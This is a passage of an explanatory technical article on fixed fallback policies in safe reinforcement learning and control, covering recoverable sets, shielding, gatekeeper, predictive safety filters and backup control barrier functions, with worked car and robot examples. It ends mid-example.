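# Fixed fallback policies in safe learning: how they are designed and how they limit the states a learner can reach

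## What is a fallback policy, and which sets of states does it determine?

A fallback policy is a simple controller that engineers design and check before a learning algorithm starts to operate a physical system, such as a robot or a gas turbine. It takes over when the learner's next action would lead to a state from which the fallback could no longer bring the system to safety, so the choice of fallback limits which states the learner can reach. Papers also call the fallback a backup policy, a safety controller or a recovery policy. The task policy is the policy that the algorithm is learning in order to perform the task, and it has no safety guarantee of its own. A safety filter replaces or alters the task policy's actions when necessary.

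A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a fallback because it learns about actions by trying them, and some may be dangerous. It receives a numerical reward for each action and comes to favour those with the highest rewards. The usual methods pick some actions at random to learn about untried ones. On an industrial plant, a bad action can wreck the machine, and Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that random exploration always carries some chance of such an action. Good behaviour at the end of training does not prevent this. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) ask for safety guarantees during learning as well, partly to avoid costly hardware failures.

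Fallbacks are also useful where no algorithm is learning. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this case. The pilot had the same role as a task policy in learning, because both are capable controllers but nobody can verify all their actions in advance.

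### States, actions and disturbances

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the coming actions, determines how it will move. For a car driving straight at a wall, two numbers are enough: the distance d to the wall and the speed v. An action, which control engineers call an input, is whatever the controller can set at each moment, here the brake and the accelerator. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. A disturbance is any influence on the next state that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a patch of wet road. Engineers usually count the errors of their model as disturbances too. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, put these pieces together in a form that amounts to

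$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k)$$

where k counts time steps, x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance, f the dynamics and π the policy. In worst-case analysis, w can take any value in a bounded set W, which the engineers fix in advance. The fallback policy is written π_fb below.

In the car example the fallback does one thing: it brakes at a constant deceleration b until the car stands still. That takes v/b seconds and v²/(2b) metres, so the car stops before the wall if

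$$\frac{v^2}{2b} \le d.$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m. At 5 m/s² it needs 40 m.

### From the constraint set to the recoverable set

The constraint set C contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. Engineers usually write it with a function h that measures the remaining margin:

$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

For the car, the margin is the distance d, and C contains every state with d ≥ 0, at any speed. C is therefore a poor guide to safety. A car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s is in C, yet it would have to brake at 20 m/s² to stop in time. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the wall about 0.6 seconds later, still moving at more than 15 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, and call such states inevitable collision states. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) warns that a controller given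 a rule of the form "do not fail at the next step" can run out of actions that satisfy it.

What has to hold is a property over time, which control theorists call invariance. A set S is invariant under a policy π if the system never leaves it while π is in charge:

$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \pi(x), w) \in S \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

If at least one policy achieves this for S, then S is controlled invariant. The car's constraint set is not controlled invariant, because no amount of braking can prevent a crash at 10 m. The smaller set of states with v²/(2b) ≤ d is, because braking keeps the car inside it. While the car brakes at exactly b, its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts with 3 m to spare stops 3 m from the wall.

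For most machines nobody can write down a large invariant set so easily. Small ones are much easier to find, and a fallback needs only a small one to aim for. This is the terminal safe set T, a region inside C in which the fallback can keep the system indefinitely:

$$T \subseteq C, \qquad x \in T \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(x), w) \in T \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

For the car, T consists of the states with v = 0 in front of the wall. Hobbs and colleagues list counterparts for machines that cannot stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a clear patch of sky, and a spacecraft can stay on a safe orbit. They warn that the set of stationary states has no volume and the slightest push takes the system out of it, so the fallback should also draw the system back from nearby states.

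Whether a region belongs in T depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. For road vehicles, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a minimal-risk-condition set that changes with the vehicle's mode of operation. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot in a narrow hospital corridor where stretchers approach at 3.0 m/s and fill the usable width. The robot would block the stretchers if it stopped, and they would eventually catch it if it retreated along the corridor, because its top speed is 2.85 m/s, so it has to enter a side room. A fallback that ends with the robot standing still in the corridor would therefore fail here, although it would work if the corridor were empty.

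Between the moment the fallback takes over and its arrival in T, disturbances make the path uncertain. The forward reachable set F_k(x) contains all states in which the system might be k steps after the fallback takes over in state x:

$$F_0(x) = \{x\}, \qquad F_{k+1}(x) = \{f(y, \pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(y), w) : y \in F_k(x),\ w \in W\}$$

Suppose the car's fallback is to brake fully, but uncertain road grip means the deceleration could be anywhere from 5 to 8 m/s². Starting at 20 m/s, the car travels between 16 and 17.5 m in the first second and between 24 and 30 m in the first two. It stops after 25 to 40 m. The range of possible positions therefore grows to 1.5 m, then 6 m, then 15 m. The sequence of these sets of possible positions around the planned path is called a tube. Brunke and colleagues describe a common way to keep a tube bounded, in which a second controller continually steers the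 true state back towards the planned one.

The recoverable set R brings the pieces together. It contains the states from which the fallback reaches T within H steps without leaving C on the way, whatever the disturbances do:

$$R = \{x : F_k(x) \subseteq C \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, H, \text{ and } F_H(x) \subseteq T\}$$

Without disturbances, each F_k(x) is a single state, and the formula becomes the definition that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives in continuous time. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) starts from the same construction for systems whose observations may include camera images.

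For the car, given enough time to stop, R is the set of states with v²/(2b) ≤ d, where v is the speed, b is the fallback's braking deceleration and d is the distance to the wall. Weaker braking makes this set smaller. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the car is recoverable if its fallback brakes at 8 m/s², which stops it in 25 m, but not if it brakes at 5 m/s², which takes 40 m. When grip is uncertain, R is determined by the worst case, so a car that might brake at only 5 m/s² needs the full 40 m even if it would usually stop in less.

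R also depends on the time limit. If the fallback brakes at 8 m/s² and has only two seconds, a car going faster than 16 m/s can't stop in time, so it is outside R however far it is from the wall. If the time limit is zero, R equals T.

R is useful to a learner because it is invariant under the fallback. If a system starts in R and follows the fallback for one step, it reaches a state from which the fallback can still succeed. The definition also accounts for the machine's inertia. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes the recoverable set as one that leaves the safe controller enough time to act.

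The definition of R names one particular fallback. The largest recoverable set V drops that restriction and contains every state from which some policy can stay within the constraints for ever:

$$V = \{x : \text{some policy keeps } x_k \in C \text{ for all } k \ge 0, \text{ whatever the disturbances}\}$$

The four sets are nested, with T ⊆ R ⊆ V ⊆ C. In the car example, if the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² but the fallback brakes at only 5 m/s², then at 20 m/s every distance from 25 m up to 40 m is in V but outside R, because the car could stop in time but its fallback brakes too weakly to do so. If the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 5 m/s², V itself shrinks and a better fallback would not help. Hobbs and colleagues work out V for a car or spacecraft that moves along a line with an acceleration between −1 and 1. Their formula is the braking rule with b = 1, so in this simple case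 a fallback that brakes as hard as possible recovers every state that any policy could.

Once the system can also move sideways, a single manoeuvre is no longer enough. *Policy Library CBF* tests a simulated robot that moves at 2 m/s towards a round obstacle and can accelerate by at most 0.5 m/s² along each axis. The robot needs 4 m to stop. It needs one second and 2 m of forward travel to shift 0.25 m sideways, which may be enough to clear the obstacle's edge. A fallback that swerves can save the robot from some states in which a fallback that brakes would hit the obstacle. Braking works better when the robot is heading for the middle of a wide obstacle. Kim and colleagues computed V for this system and found that each fixed fallback recovered only the states that suited its manoeuvre.

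They could compute V because the robot has only four state variables. The standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, divides the state space into a grid, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. For larger systems, engineers usually have to work with R or another set that they know lies inside V.

Papers differ in their vocabulary, and "safe set" is the term most likely to mislead. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* uses it for the constraint set, including states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues use it only for an invariant part of that set.

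| Set | Other names |
|---|---|
| Constraint set C | allowable set (Hobbs and colleagues); admissible states (Mehmood and colleagues) |
| Terminal safe set T | backup set (Hobbs and colleagues); terminal set (Kim and colleagues) |
| Recoverable set R | safe backward image (Hobbs and colleagues); implicit safe set (Kim and colleagues) |
| Largest recoverable set V | viability kernel (*Safe Value Functions*); maximal safe set (Schoellig and colleagues) |

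*Policy Library CBF* distinguishes between fallback and backup policies. A fallback policy is any candidate controller that the filter tests in a time-limited simulation, whether or not it passes. Only a backup policy comes with a guaranteed return to a terminal safe set. Most other papers don't make this distinction.

### Two meanings of "reachable"

Engineers may use "reachable states" to mean the states the system might drift into while the fallback runs. These make up the forward reachable sets, which a designer wants to keep small. In reinforcement learning, the term more often means the states the learner can visit and collect data from. These lie within the recoverable set, which a designer wants to make as large as possible.

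The two aims often go together, because the whole tube has to fit inside the constraints. Suppose better brakes narrow the car's range of deceleration from 5–8 m/s² to 7–8 m/s². When the car brakes at 20 m/s, the uncertainty about its stopping point falls from 15 m to under 4 m, and the distance it has to keep from the wall falls from 40 m to under 29 m.

A fallback with a smaller forward reachable set can also need more distance to stop. For example, a fallback might brake gently, at 3 m/s², and be regulated so well that the car always stops in the same place. Its forward reachable set at each moment is a single point, but it needs 67 m to stop the car from 20 m/s. Full braking on the uncertain road leaves the stopping point uncertain by 15 m but still stops the car within 40 m. A designer who compared only the size of the forward reachable sets would choose the gentle brake, and the learner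 would have to stay 27 m further from the wall at 20 m/s.

### Where the idea comes from

The arrangement is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to upgrade the control software of factories and weapons while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that left a proven improvement unused because the last attempt to change the code had shut down the whole process. The standard protection, several computers that vote on each output, did not solve the problem. The other computers outvoted the new software if only a minority ran it, and a bug in it made the system fail if a majority did.

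The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues lets new and untested software run the plant as long as the plant's state stays within limits, while a trusted safety controller is ready to take over. The controllers do not have to agree. Sha and colleagues divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller balances it, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the control could get better but not worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors.

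Lui Sha named the principle in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and returned to it in a 2008 position paper. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Sha argues that, to benefit from both, the aircraft should fly under the normal controller only within the region that the secondary controller can keep stable.

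Hans and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2008, calling it a "backup policy". They call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the system will avoid damage from there, so it lies outside V. Their test case was a simplified gas turbine with two state variables, the fuel supply and a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. More fuel gives more power and more reward, but above half of full fuel the humming grows at every step. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 3, their equations give a reward of about 2.9, more than twice the average reward of the best possible policy, so a learner that judged states by their present reward would enter this one. But even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the reward falls to about −3.6 three steps later, far below the damage limit of −1.

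Hans and colleagues ran the exploration with two fallbacks, each fixed while the learner explored. One was a simple rule, written in advance, that raised the fuel if it was at or below 0.4 and otherwise lowered it. The other was learned from 324 transitions recorded from a teacher. Neither run caused damage, and both covered large parts of the state space, but the learner explored a smaller area with the learned fallback. Hans and colleagues attribute this to the learned fallback being less safe than it could have been, which led the system to reject actions earlier than necessary. The runs also differed in how they planned paths and grouped states, so the comparison does not isolate the fallback's effect. The smaller area did little harm to the result in this small problem. With one of the two learning methods tested, the data from either run yielded a policy that matched the best possible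 average reward of 1.166.

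## How does a safety filter use the fallback to judge each action?

Practical safety filters check each action only from the machine's current situation. They use a model to predict where the action leads, then test whether the machine could still recover from there. If engineers could compute the recoverable set R in advance, a filter could simply allow any action whose next state lies in R and call on the fallback otherwise, but for most machines that computation is too large. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, adds that a robot may meet obstacles whose positions nobody knew beforehand, and that including those positions in the state makes the computation larger still.

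### Model predictive shielding

The simplest filter of this kind is Bastani's model predictive shielding. At every time step it does the following:

1. It takes the action that the task policy proposes and computes the next state, x′ = f(x, π_task(x)).
2. It simulates the fallback from x′ for up to H steps. Such a simulation is called a rollout.
3. If the rollout reaches the terminal safe set T without first leaving the constraint set C, the machine carries out the proposed action.
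4. If the rollout leaves C, or H steps pass before it reaches T, the machine carries out the fallback's action instead.

The car from the previous section has a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s² and a filter that checks every half second. The car is 36 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed. Half a second later the car would be 26 m from the wall. The fallback needs 25 m to stop, so the filter allows the action. At 26 m the task policy again proposes to hold its speed, which would bring the car to 16 m, too close to stop. The fallback brakes for this half second instead. The car is then 17 m from the wall at 16 m/s, and it needs 16 m to stop.

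The filter repeats the test at each step and returns control to the learner as soon as a proposed action passes, even if the fallback has not finished its manoeuvre. Each test takes at most H simulated steps. If the computer runs out of time, the filter can treat the state as unrecoverable, which may reduce performance but does not endanger the machine.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The fallback had two parts. A linear controller balanced the pole near the upright position, and a neural network, trained beforehand, brought the cart and pole back to the region where the linear controller works. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the task policy kept the pole within the limit even without the filter, and travelled further than it did with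 the filter. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unfiltered policy broke the limit in almost every state it visited, while the filtered policy never did. When Bastani removed the neural network from the fallback, the cart stayed safe but hardly moved, because R had shrunk to T.

### Gatekeeper

Shielding lets the task policy act for one step only if the fallback can still succeed afterwards. This can be needlessly strict. Suppose the car is approaching a level crossing at 20 m/s. It may drive over the tracks but must not stop on them, so T contains only standing positions off the tracks. The tracks begin 26 m ahead and end 36 m ahead, and the filter now checks every 0.1 seconds. If the car holds its speed for one step and then brakes, it stops after 27 m, on the tracks, so shielding makes it brake now. The car never crosses, because a single step cannot move its stopping point past the 10 m strip.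 If it instead held its speed for 0.6 seconds and then braked, it would stop safely after 37 m, beyond the tracks.

A filter called gatekeeper can find this plan because it tries many switching times. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, set out its theory. Let Valid(x, s) mean that a path from x stays in C and ends in T if it follows the task policy for s steps and then the fallback for H steps. Shielding tests only s = 1. In its basic form, gatekeeper looks for the latest valid switch:

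$$s^*(x) = \max\{s \in \{0, 1, \dots, S\} : \mathrm{Valid}(x, s)\}$$

where S is the longest stretch of the task policy that it considers. The machine commits to the resulting path, and gatekeeper searches again at the next update. If it finds no valid path, the machine stays on the one it has already committed to, including the switch to the fallback at the end.

For about half a second, the car in the example is outside R, because braking at once would leave it on the tracks. It is still safe because it has a verified plan that first takes it across. A learner using gatekeeper can therefore visit some states that shielding with the same fallback would rule out. But gatekeeper needs the task policy's actions up to the switch in advance. A learner that explores with random actions would have to draw them beforehand and follow them until gatekeeper had verified a new path.

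The latest switch is not always the best one for the task. Agrawal and Panagou let the engineer choose a cost L that measures how far the machine's path departs from the task policy's. Before the switch at time t_s the two paths are identical and the cost is zero, so the whole cost over a planning period that ends at t_e is

$$\bar{B} = \int_{t_s}^{t_e} L \, dt.$$

The cost function is never negative, so the chosen path is at most B̄ worse than the best safe path. The computer can calculate this bound while the machine runs. It also only has to search over one number, the switching time, whereas a full trajectory optimisation would have to choose every action.

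Agrawal and Panagou tested this in a simulation of three aircraft flying in formation past 24 zones within reach of enemy weapons. The aircraft cannot stop, so the terminal safe set is the leader's path, which a planner had already found to be safe. The fallback takes a follower onto that path by the shortest safe curve. With gatekeeper, no aircraft entered a zone, and the computation took 3.61 seconds. With a general trajectory optimiser, the computation took 302.65 seconds and aircraft still entered the zones, because the optimiser was not guaranteed to find a safe solution. A barrier filter took 9.49 seconds and also failed, but it had no fallback, so its failure is not evidence against the backup barrier functions described below. The simulation left out disturbances and collisions between the aircraft.

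### Predictive safety filters

In shielding and gatekeeper, the escape manoeuvre is whatever the fallback happens to do. A predictive safety filter plans a new escape at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for reinforcement learning, so that any learning algorithm could run behind it without modification. In the version that Schoellig and colleagues give, the filter looks for a sequence of N actions that solves

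$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \quad & \|u_0 - u_{\mathrm{task}}\|^2 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \in C, \quad x_N \in T
\end{aligned}$$

where x_0 is the present state and u_task is the action that the task policy proposes. The machine carries out only u_0, and then the filter plans again. If an escape exists after the proposed action, u_0 equals u_task. If not, u_0 is the nearest action after which an escape does exist.

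This filter needs a fixed fallback only inside T, where a simple linear controller may be enough. From outside T, it plans a sequence of actions to get there. In principle, it can bring the machine safely to T from any state where some sequence of N actions would do so, including every state from which a given fallback would get there in N steps. This planning makes predictive filters computationally demanding. If the dynamics and constraints are linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem is generally nonconvex, and a solver can miss a safe sequence that exists. Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding as a variant that replaces the planning with a simulation.

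Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by never discarding the last good plan. The machine starts in T with a plan that consists of N repetitions of the fallback. At each step a solver looks for a new plan, which replaces the old one if the search succeeds. If it fails, the algorithm drops the action that the machine has just carried out and adds the fallback at the end:

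$$(u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}) \;\longrightarrow\; (u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}, \pi_{\mathrm{fb}})$$

Suppose a plan has five actions and the solver then fails five times in a row. The machine carries out the four remaining actions, which bring it into T, where the fallback takes over. Koller and colleagues learn part of the model from data, so they predict a region at each step instead of a single state, and the whole region has to satisfy the constraints. They therefore guarantee that the machine breaks no constraint during its entire operation with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ.

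An old plan helps only if the machine is roughly where the model predicted. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them. Its solution steers the machine back towards the states where the original filter works.

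### Why an escape always exists

All these filters rely on the same proof by induction that the machine has a verified escape at every step. A verified escape is a plan that the filter has confirmed will keep the machine in C and end in T.

It has one at the start, because engineers start it in T or in another state from which they have checked an escape. Now suppose it has one at step k. There are two cases:

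- The filter verifies an escape that begins with the task policy's action. The machine carries out that action, and the rest of the new escape starts from the state it reaches.
- The filter finds no such escape. The machine carries out the next action of the escape it already has. The rest of that escape is still good, and the fallback extends it for as long as necessary once the machine is in T.

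Either way the machine has a verified escape at step k + 1, and so at every later step. In shielding the escape is always the fallback itself, so the argument takes a shorter form, which Bastani proves:

$$x_k \in R \;\Rightarrow\; x_{k+1} \in R$$

The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, so the machine stays safe even if that policy is a half-trained neural network or picks its actions at random. The filter only has to check the fallback's trajectory until it reaches T. Agrawal and Panagou prove that this check covers all later times, because T is invariant under the fallback.

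The safety argument depends on an accurate model. If the filter wrongly rejects an action, the machine only loses some performance, but if it wrongly accepts one, the machine may reach a state from which the fallback can't keep it safe. Bastani assumes an exact model and no disturbances. When there are disturbances, the filter has to check forward reachable sets instead of a single simulated path.

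### Backup control barrier functions

Shielding can be abrupt, since the task policy has a free hand until the last moment and then loses control entirely. A filter based on a backup control barrier function corrects the action by degrees. It starts from a number that measures how much room the fallback has left. Let p_τ be the state in which the machine would be at time τ if the fallback took over now, at time t. As before, h is the margin to the constraints, and h_T is a similar function that is zero or more only inside T. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, define the room left as the smallest margin along the fallback's path:

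$$h_R = \min\left\{\min_{t \le \tau \le t+H} h(p_\tau),\; h_T(p_{t+H})\right\}$$

H is now a length of time. The recoverable set contains exactly the states in which h_R is at least zero. The car's margin is smallest when it has stopped, which gives d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the fallback's deceleration.

The barrier condition limits how fast this room may shrink:

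$$\dot{h}_R + \alpha(h_R) \ge 0$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over time, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When there is plenty of room, the machine may use it up quickly. The permitted rate falls as the room gets smaller, and when no room is left, h_R may not decrease.

For the car, suppose α(h_R) is simply h_R, measured per second. If a is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, then h_R changes at the rate −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

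$$a \le b\left(\frac{h_R}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s², a car 45 m from the wall has 20 m to spare beyond its 25 m stopping distance. The formula gives a ≤ 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 35 m it has to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 m at the full 8 m/s². Shielding with very frequent checks would let the car hold its speed until it was almost 25 m away. The barrier filter makes the car brake earlier and more gently, and a steeper α would delay the braking.

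The plain distance d would not work as the barrier function, partly because a violation is already unavoidable from some states with d ≥ 0. Chen and colleagues also point out that the distance shrinks at the rate v regardless of the braking at that instant, so the condition would not limit the action.

At each moment, the filter picks the action u closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies the barrier condition along the whole fallback path:

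$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u} \quad & \|u - u_{\mathrm{task}}\|^2 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \tfrac{d}{dt} h(p_\tau) + \alpha(h(p_\tau)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } \tau \in [t, t+H], \\
& \tfrac{d}{dt} h_T(p_{t+H}) + \alpha(h_T(p_{t+H})) \ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

Chen and colleagues impose the condition on each point of the path because the minimum h_R can have kinks, where it has no well-defined rate of change. In practice they use a finite number of points. Alongside the rollout, the filter must also compute how much each p_τ would shift if the present state shifted slightly. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a force or an acceleration often does, every condition is linear in u and the problem is a small quadratic program.

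This program has a solution whenever the machine is in R, again because the fallback's action is always permitted. If the fallback acted now, the machine would follow the path that the filter has just predicted. The state predicted for any given time τ would not change, so the rate of change of h(p_τ) would be zero and the first condition would hold. The path ends in T, where Chen and colleagues choose α so that the fallback also meets the second condition. The machine seldom has to carry out the fallback's action, because the filter usually finds another permitted action closer to the proposal.

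The permitted action closest to the one proposed can still be a poor choice for the task. Koller and colleagues show this with a system that moves along the whole numbers by −1, 0 or +1 at each step and may not go below zero. The greatest reward is at −1, which is forbidden, and the second greatest is at +1. At 0, the task policy proposes −1. The closest safe action is to stay put, so a filter that minimises the change keeps the system at 0 forever, even though a step of +1 would reach the best safe state. To avoid this, they plan the task and the escape together, as two paths that must begin with the same action.

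### How often do the filters step in?

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (April 2026), Kim and colleagues compare backup barrier functions, shielding and gatekeeper by their filter-inactive sets. A filter's inactive set contains the states in which it leaves the task policy's action unchanged:

$$I = \{x \in C : \pi_{\mathrm{filter}}(x) = \pi_{\mathrm{task}}(x)\}$$

Among filters that keep the machine safe, one with a larger inactive set is more permissive.

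They prove that gatekeeper accepts the task policy's action in every state where shielding does. If shielding accepts the action in state x, the path that switches to the fallback after one step is valid. Gatekeeper checks every switching time, including this one, so the latest valid switch it finds is at least one step away, and it accepts the action too. The reverse does not hold, as the level crossing shows.

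The relation to barrier functions is a little weaker. Suppose the barrier filter does not change the task policy's action in x or in any nearby state of R. The machine then follows the task policy for a short time while the barrier condition keeps it in R. The fallback can take over at the end of that time, which gives gatekeeper a valid switch. This argument fails in states on the edge of the set where the barrier filter is inactive, so Kim and colleagues do not claim that gatekeeper accepts those states as well.

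They also ran two simulated driving tasks. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s must travel down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s. The fallback drives into a side pocket and waits there. In the second, a car drives along a five-lane road. Its lane is clear, another vehicle is in the next lane, and the fallback changes to an empty lane beyond that vehicle. Each result is an average over five trials with random starting conditions. The task controllers were designed by hand and involved no learning.

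| Filter | Corridor: steps under the task controller | Corridor: robot reached the goal | Highway: steps under the task controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

With the barrier filter and shielding, the robot went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never got through. With gatekeeper, it hid once, let the obstacle pass, and left once a later retreat was possible. The car in the highway test reached its goal with all three filters, but the barrier filter and shielding made it start unnecessary lane changes.

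Kim and colleagues attribute these interventions to the filters testing the escape manoeuvre instead of the task policy's own path. They call this "safety evaluation on backup". On the highway, the task controller could have safely stayed in its clear lane for the whole drive, but the escape led past another vehicle, and whenever it was blocked the filter treated the harmless action as unsafe. In a simpler simulation, a robot follows a line on one side of a round obstacle, and its fallback heads for a line on the other side. Near the obstacle the fallback's path is blocked, so shielding and the barrier filter reject many states from which the robot could safely drive past and switch later. Gatekeeper accepts more of these states, but it also requires a point within its search period at which the fallback would succeed.

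The proof that gatekeeper is at least as permissive as shielding holds for any task policy that the filter can simulate. The percentages are weaker evidence because they come from a handful of simulated runs and because Dimitra Panagou, who worked on the comparison, also helped develop gatekeeper. The corridor also suits a filter that can predict far ahead. Gatekeeper had to predict the motion of the robot and the obstacle up to 22 seconds ahead, with up to 10 seconds under the task controller followed by 12 under the fallback. This is easier with a fixed, hand-designed controller than with a policy that is still exploring.

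Looking ahead also takes computing time. In the corridor, gatekeeper averaged 10.86 milliseconds per step when it tried the switching times one after another and 1.30 when it tried them in parallel, compared with 1.31 for shielding. Using a shorter search period or more widely spaced switching times also saves computation, but Kim and colleagues warn that gatekeeper then behaves almost like shielding. They add that a poor fallback can hide gatekeeper's advantage altogether, because switching to it would succeed from too few states.

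## Why is the fallback usually fixed before learning starts?

Engineers fix the fallback in advance mainly because the safety guarantee depends on it, and because choosing a new one while the machine runs can take too much computation. They do not always fix the same parts, and some of the usual reasons justify fixing only part of the manoeuvre.

### What engineers fix

Engineers fix a complete fallback policy for shielding, gatekeeper and backup barrier functions because the filter has to simulate it. The policy can be as simple as a single manoeuvre, such as full braking. For a predictive safety filter, which plans its own escapes, they may fix only the terminal safe set T and the controller that works inside it.

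Koller and colleagues fix T and its controller, and also the feedback gains that the machine uses on the way to T. Their planned escapes have the form

$$u_t = k_t + K_t (x_t - p_t)$$

where p_t is the planned state, k_t the planned action and K_t the gain, which sets how strongly the controller corrects a deviation from the plan. Suppose a car should be moving at 20 m/s and the gain is −0.5 per second. If the car is 2 m/s too fast, the controller brakes 1 m/s² harder than planned. Koller and colleagues choose the gains beforehand, while a solver picks new planned actions at every step. The route back to T can therefore change from moment to moment, but the machine always corrects errors in the same way.

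### A guarantee that outlasts each version of the learner

A task policy changes every time the algorithm learns something, so a safety proof for one version gives little assurance about the next. Such proofs also take a lot of work. In commercial aviation, for example, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if its probability is about one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a filter avoids most of this work. Engineers verify the filter and the fallback, which have to keep the machine safe but don't have to perform the task well. They don't have to repeat this verification when the task policy changes.

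This is a good reason to fix something, but the manoeuvre itself does not have to be fixed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that any program may propose escapes, even one whose workings nobody understands, as long as the filter checks each proposal and keeps the last escape that passed if the new one fails. They simulate a spacecraft that must stay at least 0.5 km from another one. At every step, an optimiser searches for a new escape that ends on a path along which the spacecraft can coast safely without thrust. A poor optimiser would make the filter intervene more often but would not make the spacecraft unsafe.

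For the guarantee, engineers have to verify T, the controller that works inside T, and the program that checks the escapes. If they also fix the whole manoeuvre, they can test it many times in advance, it needs less computing power on board, and operators know what the machine will do.

### Safe data before there is a good model

A filter needs a model to check an escape, but a learner may start with a poor model and need data to improve it. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, assume a fallback controller that keeps the machine inside T even when the model has large errors, so the machine can collect its first data there. In their 2019 experiment with a simulated pendulum, they took 25 states in T, applied the fallback's action in each and recorded the next state. They trained the first model on these 25 results and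 then let the algorithm explore further.

Designers still have to know enough about the machine to design the fallback. In the pendulum experiment, Koller and colleagues derived the fallback from the pendulum's true equations and chose T to fit inside the region where that fallback works. The learner's own starting model ignored friction and had the wrong mass. On a real machine, the designers would not have the true equations either, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that a suitable controller and safe set are difficult to find for general systems. Some machines make this easier. For example, a car parked on level ground stays parked even if the designers don't know how well its tyres grip.

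The fallback's data are also limited to the effect of one action in each state, and they are not always necessary. In a second experiment, with a cart that balances a pole, Koller and colleagues gave the learner only a rough model and an estimate of its error at the start, with no measurements. The need for initial data therefore explains why a fallback must exist before learning starts, but not why it should stay the same once the model has improved.

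### Why gains are hard to optimise

A planned escape that is only a list of actions can't correct for disturbances, and Koller and colleagues warn that the predicted regions can then quickly become unreasonably large. Feedback gains keep these regions small. Ideally the solver would choose the best gains for each situation along with the planned actions, but they report that this "seems to be challenging" because it is numerically unstable and takes a lot of computation, so they set the gains beforehand in all their experiments.

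Goulart and Kerrigan (2005), in *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints*, show where the difficulty comes from with a system that has a single state variable:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 3, \qquad |w_k| \le 1$$

The system starts at 0 and the controller does nothing in the first step, so the first disturbance moves it to x₁ = w₀. After that the controller tries to bring it back to 0, with gain K₁ in the second step and K₂ in the third:

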